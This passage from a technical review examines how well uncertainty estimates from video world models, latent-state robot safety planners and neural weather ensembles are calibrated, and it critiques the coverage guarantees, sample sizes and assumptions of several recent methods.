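Mei and colleagues also measured the correlation between confidence and error, which should be negative. On Bridge it was −0.373 for the version with a fixed threshold and −0.172 for the version that takes the threshold as an input. For the version with bins, it was positive at first and −0.130 when they restricted the errors to bins below 0.2. They attribute the positive correlation to a lack of training examples with large errors. The negative correlations are fairly weak, but they do not contradict the calibration results, since a probe can be calibrated without distinguishing accurate values from inaccurate ones.

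In a separate comparison, the variance among several videos generated by the same model had a correlation of 0.42 with the error, while C3's confidence had a correlation of −0.36. The two signals were therefore about equally informative, but C3 works without generating extra videos.

### Fifty trajectories in unfamiliar conditions

Mei and colleagues then collected 50 trajectories with a real robot arm in a toy kitchen, ten for each of five kinds of distribution shift: new background objects, different lighting, more clutter, new target objects or arrangements, and a gripper with an object such as a towel or a plush toy attached. They gave the robot's actions to the video model and compared the generated videos with the recordings. Under extreme lighting, the model recoloured the scene to resemble its training data, and the heatmap marked the recoloured regions as uncertain. They report a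 very small loss of calibration across all the new conditions.

The evidence consists of heatmaps for individual trajectories and one pooled calibration plot, with no detection rate or false-alarm rate. With only ten trajectories per condition, estimates of either rate would be rough. Most of the shifts changed how the scene looked rather than how it moved. For example, the objects attached to the gripper were too light to noticeably alter the robot's dynamics. A heavier arm or a slippery table would have tested changes in dynamics.

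The theory behind C3 does not cover these conditions. By the definition of a proper scoring rule, the probe is calibrated if training finds the best possible solution. This guarantee applies to the training distribution, as Mei and colleagues say, and it gives no error bound for a finite data set. They cite convergence results for the training algorithm, but for networks like these, such results generally show only that training approaches a point where the gradient is zero, which need not be the best solution. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) describes the same limitation for C3 and similar methods.

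Long rollouts may be another difficulty. When Mei and colleagues generated the confidence estimates with diffusion forcing, which gives each frame its own noise level, the expected calibration error rose to about 33 points, mostly from underconfidence. They suspect that the recurrence caused the increase. They also warn that a model with a short history may lose information about which regions were uncertain.

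*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) looks for likely failures without training another network. It derives warning signals from the three stages of a video world model: compressing the frames, predicting the next latent state, and turning that state back into an image.

### Confidence in a whole video

S-QUBED gives one uncertainty score for everything a text-to-video model might generate from a prompt. Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar (2025), in *How Confident are Video Models?*, designed it to separate vague instructions from a lack of knowledge:

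1. A language model writes ten more detailed versions of the prompt. "A cat doing something" might become a cat jumping or a cat eating on a couch.
2. The video model generates ten videos from each detailed prompt.
3. Other networks convert the prompts and videos into vectors. The method fits a bell-shaped distribution on a sphere to each group of vectors and computes its entropy, a measure of spread.

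The entropy of the detailed prompts represents vagueness, which the paper counts as aleatoric uncertainty. The average entropy of the videos from one detailed prompt represents lack of knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty. If ℓ is the original prompt, Z the detailed one and V the video, the paper states that

h(V | ℓ) = h(V | Z) + h(Z | ℓ).

The right-hand side is in fact the joint entropy of the detailed prompt and the video. If two detailed prompts always lead to the same video, the video is certain, but the formula still includes the uncertainty about which prompt is chosen.

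The split is also questionable for random events. However detailed a request for a video of a rolling die is, a perfect model should still produce videos showing each of the six results. S-QUBED would count this variation as ignorance. On the other hand, a model that makes the same mistake every time would get a low uncertainty score.

Mei and colleagues tested whether higher uncertainty went with lower accuracy, which they measured by how similar the generated and real videos were in meaning. They could not compare uncertainty with an observed frequency, because they measured it as an entropy rather than a probability of being right. The rank correlation between total uncertainty and accuracy was negative at the 99% confidence level on one data set, but only at 89.9% on the other. They also tested the two components of uncertainty separately on both data sets. Of the six results, including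 the two for total uncertainty, two reach the usual 95% level, and none concerns coverage.

A score for part of a video can still be useful. *SC3-Eval* (2026), which evaluates robot policies inside a video model, ends a rollout early if its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The threshold, tuned on 30 trajectories, stopped about 4.9% of rollouts. Performance was stable with thresholds up to 2.5 times as high, but fell when the threshold was halved.

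### Whether the generated futures vary enough

The spread of generated videos is a good measure of uncertainty only if the model reproduces real randomness. *CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine scenes whose outcome probabilities are known, including a die, a roulette wheel and a Galton board, in which a ball falls through rows of pegs into one of 11 bins. Six leading video models each generated 32 videos per scene from the same first frame and prompt. A vision-language model read the outcome from the last frame and agreed with human readers on 93.8% of a sample of 162 videos.

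Of the 44 combinations of model and scene with enough readable videos, 28 were significantly miscalibrated. The models mostly produced too few of the possible outcomes. Every dice video from Google's Veo 3.1 showed the same number, and its walker always turned the same way at a symmetrical junction. No model was best on every scene.

The other 16 combinations are inconclusive, because 32 videos can reveal only large errors. For example, if a model's walker turned left 60% of the time, the test would detect this only about 12% of the time. Sadeghi and colleagues found that weakening guidance, a setting that makes a model follow the prompt more closely, produced more varied outcomes but fewer readable videos in the only model on which they could test it.

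An engineer who generated 32 dice videos with Veo 3.1 would conclude that the result was certain. Sampling more videos from the same model would not correct that conclusion.

Wan, Gan and Zhan (2026) address a related problem in *Learning to Be Uncertain*. Many models trained on video learn to predict only a single future. They train an ensemble to predict frames at randomly chosen horizons, with a loss that encourages the variance to grow with the horizon. After further training on control tasks, their model outperformed earlier models on three sets of benchmarks. As with other ensembles, good performance on control tasks is weak evidence about coverage.

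A model whose variance grows can still be miscalibrated, because the correct growth rate depends on whether errors cancel or accumulate, and in some systems the variance should shrink. For example, a ball rolling in a bowl may be hard to predict after one second, but after a minute it is almost certainly at the bottom.

C3 can therefore help an engineer find the parts of a video that are likely to be wrong, and S-QUBED can help rank prompts by how unreliable their videos are. Like the method of Wan and colleagues, though, they don't give a verifier a set of complete futures that contains the true one with a stated probability.

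### Conformal sets for measured quantities and whole fields

If a verifier can use a quantity measured in the images, it may not need a set of images. Suppose a program reads the cart's position from each generated frame. The engineer generates videos for the calibration runs, compares the readings with the cart's true positions, and uses the largest error in each run as that run's score. The usual trajectory-wide guarantee then applies. *Conformal Coverage Guarantees for Any Video Temporal Grounder* (2026) applies the same idea to existing videos, producing time intervals that contain the described moment at the chosen rate.

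The true positions should come from a separate sensor. If the engineer reads them from the real video with the same program, the guarantee covers only the readings. If the program misreads 6% of runs, 95% coverage of the readings would guarantee only 89% coverage of the true positions. Some generated videos may also have no readable outcome, and the set must then include every possible outcome. In *CaliBench*, no model produced more than three readable videos out of 32 for a double pendulum.

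Some recent work does build conformal sets around whole generated frames or fields. *PHDME* (2026) calibrates the mean squared error of physical fields that a diffusion model generates on a grid. The guarantee covers only the average error over the grid, so a large error in a small area can still fall within the bound, as with the misplaced cart. The method also pools several generated samples for each calibration case and treats each sample as a separate data point. Twenty samples for each of five cases would give 100 scores, which would appear to be enough for 95% coverage, but a new case would still have a one in six chance of being harder than all five. With many calibration cases, pooling the samples makes little difference to coverage.

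*Km-scale dynamical downscaling through conformalized latent diffusion models* (2025) puts conformal intervals around detailed climate fields. The intervals are meant to vary with place and conditions, because intervals of average width do not show where a particular field is most uncertain.

*Conformal Prediction for Time-Dependent PDEs* (2026) measures how the coverage of bands around whole fields changes over 20 steps. One band of constant width, with a target coverage of 90%, had 91% coverage after the first step and 68% after the twentieth. When one coefficient in the test problem had the opposite sign, coverage rose to 98% instead.

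Other methods calibrate the model's latent predictions without turning them back into images. In *Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models*, Wang (2026) calibrates how many steps a latent rollout stays accurate enough to use. Seo and Bajcsy calibrate a set of distributions over the next latent state.

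## Experiments on control through latent states

A planner doesn't need predicted images if it can judge safety from latent states. Error can then enter at three links:

1. An encoder compresses the camera image into a latent state, and may discard something that matters for safety.
2. A predictor computes the next latent state from the current one and an action. Its errors can build up over a rollout.
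3. A classifier labels each predicted latent state as safe or unsafe, and may be wrong even if the prediction is exact.

Conformal prediction can bound the error at the second link, which is the difference between the predicted latent state and the encoding of the next real image. The bound does not cover information the encoder discards. Suppose a thin wire hangs across the cart's track, and the encoder produces the same latent state with or without it. Even if the predictor is exactly right and every set contains the true latent state, no classifier can tell from that state whether the cart is about to hit the wire. More calibration data would not help, because the encoder would omit the wire from those images too.

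In the extreme case, called collapse, an encoder maps every image to the same vector. The prediction error is then zero, and a set containing a single point has perfect coverage. One of the models Wang trained for the study of trust horizons had a one-step error of 0.004, compared with 1.1 to 5.9 for the models in the same test that had not collapsed, and Wang excluded it as collapsed.

### Robust planning from pixels

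*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) extends robust planning with conformal ellipsoids from measured states to images. Its method, SLS², uses system level synthesis, as Srinivasan and colleagues' planner did. In the tasks with safety constraints, the encoder reduces a 224 × 224 pixel image to 5 or 12 numbers. The latent state has 10 or 24 dimensions because it also includes the change in each number since the previous image, which gives some information about speed.

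SLS² calibrates three things:

- **One-step errors.** The score of an error e is eᵀΣ⁻¹e, where Σ is a covariance estimated from half of the calibration transitions. Σ gives the ellipsoid its shape, and a conformal threshold q from the other half gives it its size. The method divides the permitted error α equally among the steps of a plan.
- **Familiar latent states.** A second ellipsoid contains 90% of the calibration states.
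- **The classifier.** Its threshold limits the share of held-out unsafe images that it accepts as safe.

The planner computes a tube, which is a sequence of reachable sets around the planned latent path. The whole tube must stay within the familiar region and on the safe side of the classifier's threshold. Plans cover 5 or 10 steps, and the robot replans after each action.

Nath and colleagues tested SLS² on three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-joint arm must avoid a range of joint angles. In Cube, a robot arm must move a cube without raising its gripper above 9 cm, and in Rope, two arms must carry a rope over an obstacle. The table gives the share of runs that stayed safe:

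| Planner | Reacher | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLS² | 100% | 94.29% | 100% |
| No tubes | 100% | 30.56% | 69.44% |
| No tubes or familiar region | 100% | 25.00% | 77.78% |
| No safety constraints | 0% | 0% | 54.29% |

The paper reports 35 trials per task, each with random start and goal conditions. The 94.29% figure fits this, as 33 out of 35, but 30.56% is 11 out of 36, so the number of trials seems to have differed slightly between planners.

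The trials cannot establish that SLS² is safe 95% of the time on any task. Thirty-five runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 8.2%, as calculated earlier, and with two failures, as on Cube, the limit is about 17%. The trials do show that the tubes helped on Cube and Rope. If the tubes had made no difference on Rope, the chance of all 11 failures occurring with the planner that lacked them would have been about 1 in 4,000. On Reacher, the planners without tubes were just as safe, and the familiar region had no clear effect on any task.

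It is less clear whether calibration caused the improvement. The planners without tubes left no margin for prediction errors, and a margin chosen by hand might have worked as well. The ellipsoids are also probably much wider than a single constraint requires. If α = 10% applies to a whole ten-step plan on Cube, each ellipsoid has to contain 99% of errors. For normally distributed errors that vary in all 24 dimensions, it extends about 6.6 standard deviations in every direction. The Cube classifier is linear, so only errors in one direction affect its output, and a margin of 2.3 standard deviations would be enough. The robot could therefore have stayed safe even with errors more than twice as large as the calibration errors.

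Nath and colleagues plot individual rollouts inside their tubes but do not report how often the tubes contained the true latent states, which would test the tubes directly. They also did not test under a deliberate distribution shift, and their runs with real robot arms used the planner without tubes.

### What the theorem assumes

According to the theorem for SLS², the true latent states stay in the tube for a whole plan with probability at least 1 − α. One assumption is that each error the robot meets while following the plan is exchangeable with the calibration errors. The calibration transitions came from the same expert rollouts that Nath and colleagues used for training. (The main text describes the calibration data as held out. If the model did train on any of those transitions, their errors would be too small.)

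The planner can shift the system away from the calibration data, and on Cube the safety constraint may do so as well. Without the constraint, the planner raised the gripper too high in every run, which Nath and colleagues attribute to the model's training. Low paths may therefore be rare in the calibration data, yet the constraint requires them. The familiar region reduces this problem, but an ellipsoid around the data can contain gaps, and it doesn't check whether the action is familiar.

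The theorem also assumes that the disturbance sets used in planning contain the error sets at the states the robot actually reaches. On Cube and Rope this holds because Σ is the same everywhere. On Reacher, a network predicts a different Σ for each state and action. The planner evaluates Σ along the planned path, so the assumption can fail when the robot deviates from that path.

The proof also has a gap. It assumes that deviations from the plan follow a linear approximation of the predictor, but the predictor is a nonlinear neural network. The approximation error could push the state out of the tube even if every one-step error stayed within its ellipsoid. Koller and colleagues' method for Gaussian processes explicitly accounts for such errors.

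The guarantee is weak even if all its assumptions hold. Nath and colleagues set the permitted error rate α to 10% on Reacher and Cube but to 40% on Rope. If α applies to a whole ten-step plan, the theorem guarantees only 60% coverage on Rope, which allows an error of 4% per step. Because the robot replans after every action, the permitted error adds up to 100% after 25 actions. The theorem therefore does not explain the perfect safety record on Rope.

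The theorem covers the tube but not the classifier. Calibration limits the share of unsafe images the classifier accepts, provided that new unsafe images resemble those used for calibration. The images it wrongly accepts are probably close to the boundary, for example with the gripper just above 9 cm. A planner looking for a short path may follow that boundary, so it could encounter these mistakes far more often than a random sample of unsafe images would suggest.

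### An alarm for unfamiliar predictions

A robot can try to avoid situations in which its predictions are unreliable, instead of bounding the prediction error. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example of why this is hard. A world model of a simulated car had no training data from inside one of the obstacles. When the car entered that obstacle, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe position. The predicted latent state looked normal, so checking that state alone would not have revealed the error.

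A method presented at the Conference on Robot Learning in 2025 trains an ensemble to predict the next latent state and measures how much its members disagree. Disagreement is the entropy of the members' combined distribution minus their average individual entropy, so noise that all members predict adds little to it. The method treats transitions with disagreement above a threshold as failures, like known hazards, and trains a fallback policy inside the world model to avoid both. A safety filter replaces the robot's intended action with the fallback action if the intended one would lead to a state from which the fallback policy is not expected to keep the robot safe.

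Seo and colleagues calibrate the threshold on whole trajectories. For each trajectory, they find the level of disagreement that only a small share of its steps exceed, then set the threshold to a conformal quantile of these levels. If a new trajectory is exchangeable with the calibration trajectories, then with the chosen probability, no more than that share of its steps will trigger an alarm.

This guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data, but it does not determine how often an unfamiliar and dangerous transition will trigger the alarm. An alarm that went off at random during 5% of trajectories, regardless of what the robot did, would also have a false-alarm rate of 5%. The ensemble's alarm should do better, but it will not go off if all the ensemble's members make the same mistake on the cart's oily patch.

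The miss rate therefore has to be measured in experiments. In one test, the car's model trained on 1,000 safe trajectories, with no data from the unsafe region. With the calibrated threshold, the filter classified 7% of safe states as unsafe and 5% of unsafe states as safe. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced false alarms to 2% but increased misses to 57%. A version that measured familiarity from the latent state without the action missed 44% of unsafe states.

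In a harder simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The models trained on 3,000 trajectories, and each filter was tested from 1,000 starting conditions:

| Filter | Failures | Safe successes | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 0% |
| Known hazards only | 30% | 68% | 7% |
| Known hazards and variance between members | 18% | 54% | 51% |
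| Known hazards and the new disagreement measure | 20% | 72% | 38% |

The remaining runs ended without a success or a failure. The new measure gave the highest number of safe successes, but the robot still failed in one run out of five. On a real robot playing Jenga, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse, and the new filter prevented more of the failures than one that guarded only against known hazards.

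Seo and colleagues say their statistical guarantee applies only to a component of the system. They also note that the model may predict a familiar transition incorrectly.

### Safety forecasts from camera images

Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, measured errors at separate stages of the prediction process. Their systems use recent camera images to predict whether a machine under a fixed controller will be safe a given number of steps later. Some systems forecast latent states or images and then classify them, while others predict the safety label directly from the observations. The tests used a simulated racing car, a simulated cart-pole and a Donkey Car, a small real vehicle.

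For a verifier, the most important number is the miss rate, the share of unsafe outcomes that the system predicts to be safe. On the racing car, a forecaster with a discrete latent state missed 18% of unsafe outcomes at 60 steps and 36% at 180. A single network without a separate forecast missed 27% and 54%. On the Donkey Car, the two methods had similar miss rates at 90 steps, 42% and 43%.

Mao and colleagues also tested the safety classifiers separately, on normal images and on 500 hand-labelled predicted images that were strongly distorted. They compared a standard image classifier, a latent classifier, and an image classifier with unsupervised domain adaptation, which adjusts to new images without safety labels. The adaptation method alters each image in several ways, such as rotating it or changing its contrast, and averages the classifier's answers. It then changes the network's weights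 slightly to make that average more decisive. The table gives miss rates on normal images, followed by those on distorted ones:

| Classifier | Racing car | Cart-pole | Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.4% → 53% | 0.5% → 22% | 2.7% → 18% |
| Latent | 2.2% → 31% | 0.6% → 18% | 3.1% → 12% |
| Image with adaptation | 0.6% → 7% | 1.3% → 17% | 3.2% → 9% |

The image classifier was nearly perfect on real images of the racing car but missed more than half of the unsafe cases in distorted predictions. Accuracy on real images is therefore a poor guide to accuracy at the end of a rollout. Adaptation helped on all three systems, especially the racing car, but it doesn't bound the miss rate. It also makes answers more decisive, which makes wrong answers worse. The test covered distortions introduced by the world model, not new physical conditions such as a wet track.

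A separate conformal step puts bounds on the predicted probability of safety. It sorts cases into groups by predicted probability, repeatedly resamples each group, and bounds the gap between the average prediction and the observed share of safe outcomes. For a target of 95%, the bounds held in 96% to 99% of tests and extended an average of 4 to 9 percentage points on either side. These tests used a random split of the same data, so they do not measure coverage under distribution shift.

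Mao and colleagues suggest that the intervals will widen when conditions are unfamiliar. But the calibration fixes one width for each group. If a shift makes the system wrongly predict a 99% chance of safety, the interval is only as wide as it would be for a familiar case with the same prediction.

### How many steps to trust

To calibrate the length of a latent rollout, Wang starts from the typical one-step error δ and the rate λ at which the predictor magnifies errors. The estimated error after H steps is

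δ(1 + e^λ + e^(2λ) + … + e^((H−1)λ)),

and the trust horizon is the largest H for which this stays below a chosen tolerance. With δ = 0.1 and a tolerance of 1, the horizon is 10 steps if λ = 0 but only 5 if λ = 0.2, which is close to Wang's typical estimate. A conformal factor then enlarges the whole error curve if the estimated horizons were too long on calibration data. For a new test exchangeable with the calibration tests, the certified horizon is no longer than the measured one with probability at least 1 − α.

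In 50 tests, no certified horizon was too long, so the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of such errors is 5.8%. The horizons were short, between one and eight steps, and the certified horizon was typically about two-thirds as long as the measured one.

Wang also tested a shift in which the calibration data came from some orientations of a scene and the test data from others. A model is equivariant under rotation if rotating the scene and the action rotates its prediction in the same way. If the real system has the same symmetry, the errors are equally large in every orientation, so calibration in one orientation is valid for all. An oily patch on one side of a table would break the real system's symmetry.

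On a three-dimensional manipulation task, three equivariant models had no horizons that were too long after calibration in a single sector of orientations. For one ordinary model, 40% of horizons were too long after calibration in one sector, 21% after two, and 11% after four. A second ordinary model had none that were too long, but its certified horizons were typically 38% as long as the measured ones. On a two-dimensional task, ordinary models did as well as equivariant ones.

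Wang calls the certificate "a conservative, distributional audit rather than a global reachability guarantee". It limits how often the horizon is too long for data like the calibration data, but does not show that the system avoids unsafe states. It also measures error in latent units, so a hazard the encoder discards does not affect it.

Trust horizons have not yet proved useful for planning. Across ten trained models, Wang found no detectable link between the trust horizon and the planning horizon that worked best, although the test was too small to rule one out. Replacing the actions with zeros left the one-step error unchanged, so the predictor was barely using them. The trust horizon of such a model can be correctly calibrated even though the model's predictions give a planner almost no basis for choosing between actions.

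## Weather forecasting as evidence from daily use

Weather services now issue neural forecasts several times a day and compare them with the weather that follows. This record is much longer than that of the robot experiments, most of which took place in simulators or had only a few dozen runs. The forecasts are also true rollouts, which advance the state of the atmosphere in steps of 6 or 12 hours for up to 15 days. Repeating a rollout with different random noise gives an ensemble.

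Weather is easier to model than robotics tasks in some respects. A forecast doesn't change the weather, and no planner favors actions whose results the model overestimates. The networks train on about 40 years of global data. Each forecast starts from an analysis, a physics-based estimate of the current atmosphere that uses the latest observations. Forecasters can also compare the networks with physics-based ensembles, especially the 50-member ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

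### How the networks produce an ensemble

Google DeepMind's GenCast is a diffusion model. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *GenCast*, describe how it generates one trajectory:

1. Start with a global map of pure noise.
2. Refine the noise repeatedly with a neural network, which also receives the two latest weather states.
3. Add the result to the latest state to get the weather 12 hours later.
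4. Repeat this 30 times, with new noise each time, to reach 15 days.

GenCast trains only on single steps. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) describe FGN, a later Google DeepMind model, in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*. FGN needs only one pass through a network for each six-hour step. It represents aleatoric uncertainty by drawing 32 random numbers at every step and using them to alter the network's internal calculations. For epistemic uncertainty, it uses a deep ensemble of four networks, and each trajectory keeps the same network for all 60 steps.

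FGN's training minimises the CRPS, which it estimates from two samples x₁ and x₂ and the true value y:

½|x₁ − y| + ½|x₂ − y| − ½|x₁ − x₂|.

This "fair" estimate, averaged over many pairs of independent samples, equals the CRPS of the distribution they come from. But a single pair can give a misleading score. For example, if x₁ equals y, the score is zero wherever x₂ lies. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) introduces an "almost fair" version that avoids a degeneracy in the fair score. ECMWF used it to train the first version of its neural ensemble, AIFS ENS.

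The CRPS scores each place and variable separately, so it does not directly reward correct dependence between them. When forecasts were averaged over larger areas, FGN's CRPS was still 8.7% lower than GenCast's on average. Alet and colleagues suggest this is because the same 32 numbers determine the variation across the whole map, which makes it hard for neighbouring places to vary independently. They do not claim that this guarantees a correct joint distribution.

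### Calibration over 15 days

Weather researchers typically use the spread–skill ratio, which is an ensemble's spread divided by its error. This is the inverse of the spread–error ratio defined earlier, so values below 1 indicate overconfidence.

Price and colleagues tested GenCast on weather from 2019, after its training data ended. GenCast had a significantly better CRPS than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. GenCast's spread–skill ratio was usually close to 1, and its rank histograms tended to be flat. They also made an ensemble from GraphCast, a deterministic network, by varying its starting conditions. That ensemble was consistently overconfident, with U-shaped rank histograms.

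In tests on 2023 data, FGN's spread–skill ratio was very close to 1 at all lead times. Its CRPS was on average 6.5% lower than that of an operational version of GenCast, which was slightly less well calibrated over the first five to seven days. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared both networks with the physics-based ensemble on temperatures over land in 2022. The networks appeared well calibrated, while the physics-based ensemble had a spread–skill ratio of 0.65 to 0.7 at short lead times, rising to about 0.88 after five days.

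Neural rollouts therefore don't have to become more overconfident with every step, the way the robot ensemble in Singh's test did. Results for the first day or two are less certain because, as Price and colleagues point out, using a single analysis as the truth favours ensembles with too little spread at short lead times. At a lead time of zero, an ensemble whose members all equal the analysis would score best, even though the analysis contains errors.

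These tests also check each lead time separately, so they do not measure coverage of a whole trajectory. The range spanned by 50 perfectly calibrated members contains the truth about 96% of the time at one step. If misses were independent across steps, the range would contain the truth at all 30 of GenCast's steps only about 30% of the time.

### Results from daily use

ECMWF began running AIFS ENS operationally on 1 July 2025. The scorecard in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025), published after the launch, still tests the system on past data, from March 2024 to March 2025. AIFS ENS improved on the physics-based ensemble by up to 25% for conditions above the surface, but the physics-based ensemble was better at predicting wind speed 10 metres above the ground when compared with station measurements.

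*Forecast performance 2025*, by Haiden and Chevallier, summarises ECMWF's verification of its operational forecasts. AIFS ENS and its deterministic counterpart typically reduced errors by 5% to 15% in the medium range. The article also compares the CRPS of the neural and physics-based ensembles for near-surface temperature from August 2025 to February 2026, a period entirely after the launch. ECMWF's advisory committee noted a small decrease in skill over 12 months for AIFS and several other neural models, but the published assessment gives no cause.

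Most of these figures concern accuracy. The operational evidence on calibration is less favourable than the tests of GenCast and FGN. According to ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues*, the ensemble's spread is larger than its error for a range of variables, including temperature at a pressure of 850 hectopascals (roughly 1.5 km up) between days 2 and 8. Lang and Magnusson think this is probably because AIFS ENS starts from the same perturbations as the physics-based ensemble but has smaller errors than that ensemble. ECMWF is investigating whether rescaling the perturbations would correct the excess spread.

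Daily use also exposed a distribution shift caused by a system upgrade rather than the weather. In May 2026, ECMWF upgraded the physics-based system that supplies the starting states for AIFS ENS. ECMWF found that the first version of AIFS ENS performed worse when it started from the new system's data, so it introduced a second version on the same day, fine-tuned partly on such data. ECMWF could prepare because it had planned the upgrade. A robot whose camera someone replaces without warning could face a similar shift with no new data for fine-tuning.

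### Record-breaking heat

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three deterministic neural networks with ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast on record-breaking local heat, cold and wind. The physics-based forecast did better. The networks underestimated how often records were broken and by how much, and their errors grew with the margin by which a record was broken.

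This result concerns accuracy, not calibration, and part of it would occur even with a perfect forecast of the average. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is normally distributed with a mean of 36°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, and the local record is 39°C. On days that break the record, the temperature averages 39.9°C, so a correct forecast of the mean is 3.9°C too low on average. On days that beat the record by at least 2°C, the same forecast averages 5.6°C too low. Networks trained to minimise squared error predict values close to the mean, whereas the high-resolution forecast is a single simulation that can reach extreme values. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection in *Beyond the record*. Zhang's group is now testing probabilistic models, according to Physics World.

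Wessel and colleagues tested probabilistic forecasts. They defined a record as a temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and time of day, and looked for such records in 2022. They also corrected the physics-based ensemble with ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), a standard method that here turns the ensemble into a recalibrated normal distribution.

| Forecast | CRPS improvement at 3 days | Observed records ÷ forecast records | Records above every member |
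|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based ensemble | – | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| Physics-based with EMOS | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 17% | about 0.95 | 11–21% |
| FGN | 25% | about 0.97 | 9–17% |

The third column is the most direct test of calibration. Records were 48% more common than the physics-based ensemble's probabilities implied, while both networks' predictions were within about 6% of the actual number. EMOS overcorrected and predicted about 39% more records than occurred. Its average spread was about right, but it was poorly calibrated for the rarest events, as one would expect if the normal distribution has the wrong shape.

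The last column is harder to interpret because it includes only cases in which a record was broken. If a record lies two standard deviations above the forecast mean, then in about 60% of the cases that break it, even a perfect 50-member ensemble will have no member as high as the outcome. EMOS does as well as the networks in this column, but it does so by predicting too many records.

The test is less demanding than it seems for two reasons. Both networks had trained on data up to the end of 2021, so some of the "records" in 2022 may have been lower than temperatures from 2018 to 2021 in their training data. A local record may also be ordinary weather somewhere else. A temperature of 40°C is extreme in London but not in the Sahara, and a network that uses the same weights everywhere can learn from both. There are also far fewer independent events than grid points, since one heatwave can break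 records across a whole region.

Van Velthoven and colleagues took weather records from 1979 to 2021 and tested how well forecasts predicted extremes as the margin beyond those records increased. Four neural ensembles scored better than the physics-based one for heat and cold at almost every lead time and margin. Their advantage for wind shrank as margins and lead times grew. Even with better scores, some networks gave incorrect probabilities, predicting too many or too few records overall.

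Van Velthoven and colleagues found that the physics-based ensemble predicted large heat records too often, whereas Wessel and colleagues found that it predicted records too rarely. The two studies used different grids, margins and reference data. Van Velthoven and colleagues mainly used ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, while Wessel and colleagues used operational analyses. When Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined deterministic forecasts for 2020, they found that changing only the reference data could reverse the ranking of the models. An ensemble can therefore be calibrated against one estimate of the weather but not against another.

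### Storms that the training data left out

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created a stricter test in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by removing strong storms from the training data. They trained five versions of FourCastNet, a deterministic network, on data from 1979 to 2015. One version had all the data. For another, they removed every sample in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which roughly excludes Category 3 to 5 cyclones. Two lacked strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, and the fifth was a control.

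They then tested the networks on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. The version trained without strong cyclones could not forecast them accurately. The versions trained on strong cyclones in other basins were more promising, which supports the idea that networks can transfer what they learn between regions. All five versions had similar accuracy on global weather, so an engineer who looked only at the global score would have missed the failure.

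The test does not show whether a probabilistic network would at least have become more uncertain. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues tested probabilistic networks on 178 cyclones in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), but did not remove any cyclones from the training data. In 2025, FGN gave better probabilities for a storm's position than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare. But both FGN and GenCast predicted peak winds that were too weak at short and intermediate lead times. Rank histograms showed that their wind forecasts around the storms had too little spread, and the observed wind was too often stronger than every ensemble member predicted. Haiden and Chevallier report a similar bias toward weak winds in ECMWF's operational neural forecasts.

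Part of the bias may come from the choice of storms. Chalumeau and colleagues included only cyclones that reached hurricane strength, and even a perfect ensemble would include some futures in which they did not. This choice cannot explain all of the bias, because the physics-based ensemble's peak winds were within 10% of the reference for the same storms. The networks also trained mainly on ERA5, which underestimates the strongest winds.

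Global calibration can look good despite such errors because cyclones cover only about 0.5% of the map. If a model's 95% intervals contained the truth only 50% of the time near cyclones, global coverage would fall by about 0.2 percentage points.

### A changing climate and a changing model

There is less evidence about forecasts in a warming climate. In their preprint, Sun and colleagues cite a study by Rackow and colleagues that found relatively robust forecasting skill under climate change, but good skill doesn't guarantee good coverage. Fifteen-day forecasts also avoid much of the difficulty because each starts from an up-to-date analysis. The network only has to predict how an already warmer atmosphere will develop over the next two weeks, not decades of warming.

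Daily verification can show whether average calibration is getting worse as the climate changes. Forecasters can then correct it, for example with adaptive conformal inference, although that method guarantees coverage only on average over the long run.

Rare events take too long to check in this way. Sun and colleagues' test set has 20 Category 5 cyclones in six years. At that rate, a forecaster would wait about 18 years for the 59 cases needed to establish 95% coverage, even with no misses. But ECMWF replaced the first version of AIFS ENS after just over ten months in operation.
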